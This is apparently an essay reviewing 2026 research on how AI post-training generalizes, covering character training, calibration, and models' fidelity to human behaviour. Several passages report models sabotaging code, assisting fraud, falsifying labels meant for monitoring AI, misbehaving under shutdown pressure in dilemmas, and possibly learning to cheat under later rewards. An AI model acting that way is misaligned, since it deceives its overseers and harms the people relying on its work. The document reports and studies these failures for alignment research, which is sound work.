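Developers also try to train epistemic traits directly. *Narrative Landscape* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's character training as an attempt to instill traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. The paper's own experiment shows that finished models have stable individual preferences in story elements. Six models repeatedly chose 20 elements for a story from a list of 200. Two of GPT-5's selections typically shared about nine elements, while two of Qwen's shared about three, slightly more than the two expected by chance. Choices generally differed more between models than between instructions to write well or creatively.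 These preferences don't show whether a model treats contrary evidence fairly, and because the experiment compared only finished models, it doesn't show which stage of training produced them.

### Narrow lessons and broad shifts

Anthropic's researchers differ somewhat in tone about how well such training generalizes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues, in *Teaching Claude Why*, emphasize the methods that generalized, but they also report many failures, so the two accounts are compatible. The obvious approach, training a model on examples of the behavior that a test measures, will probably produce a narrow result.

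The original problem was itself a case of narrow learning. Nearly all the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. The models behaved well in chats but sometimes badly when they could send emails or run programs. Kutasov and colleagues later added descriptions of tools to the training chats, without giving the model any reason to use them. Behavior in the dilemmas then improved faster, though the effect was small. The earlier training had evidently tied good behavior partly to the chat format.

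Leading models from several developers have misbehaved in unfamiliar settings. In case studies Anthropic published in July 2026, they sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI.

Post-training can also change behavior broadly without teaching an epistemic habit. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict what people do in psychology experiments. Their data include almost 26 million responses from 208,021 people. Post-training made models worse at predicting people's responses in every area of psychology that the researchers compared. The average loss was .11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and .14 for those trained to reason. The loss was larger in newer models, rising from .02 in Qwen2 to .16 in Qwen3.5.

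The loss was greatest in experiments on reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues suggest that models pick up human biases in pre-training and that reasoning training then replaces them with correct answers. Most people given the Linda problem, for example, choose the feminist bank teller, so a model that predicts people well should give that answer a high probability, and training the model to answer correctly should lower it. If this explanation is correct, part of the shift away from human responses is a gain in rational performance.

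But correcting human biases can't explain the whole shift, because it also appears in tasks such as deciding whether "seaplane" is an English word, where people have no bias to correct. Nor can the whole shift be explained by post-trained models being less random than people. If that were the only change, a model's most probable answer should match people's answers at least as often as it did before post-training, and it did not. A model's being less like people is therefore not a measure of good judgment.

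The same study gives a clearer example of generalization. Researchers trained a model, Centaur, on participants' behavior in some of these experiments, and it also became better at predicting people's behavior in experiments it had not been trained on, by .28 standard deviations on average. Post-training can thus teach a model a way of responding that carries over to new tasks. In this case, the model learned to respond as people do, including making the errors they make.

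### Pressure and further training

A habit that generalizes to unfamiliar tasks may still fail under pressure. The ethical dilemmas included such pressure, since the model had a strong goal and sometimes faced a shutdown, and the advice training remained effective there. Damani and colleagues' model stated its confidence, but nobody challenged it. A harder test would add the unsupported objections that researchers use to measure sycophancy.

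Good behavior may also depend on which character the model is playing. Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in a dilemma when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models answered "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" differently, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this difference. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the models do not fully identify with the Claude character. A company that gives its assistant another name might therefore benefit less from the training, and this could also apply to epistemic habits.

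Post-training has many stages, so a habit from one stage also has to survive the next. Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning. Three of the four had first been trained on documents about the constitution. These three kept their advantage throughout, and all continued to improve. However, the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, which the documents also encouraged. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods might not stop a model from learning to cheat if later rewards encouraged cheating.

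Calibration faces that kind of opposition, because developers train most reasoning models with rewards for correct answers alone. Damani and colleagues cite several studies in which well-calibrated models became overconfident after reinforcement learning. Their own model stopped expressing what little doubt it had shown, even on tasks far from its training, such as mathematics and common sense. Of the epistemic tendencies in these experiments, unconditional certainty spread most completely. To find out whether a better habit can last, researchers could take the model that learned to state honest confidence, train it further on mathematics with rewards for correctness alone, and repeat the hedging test on beetles.
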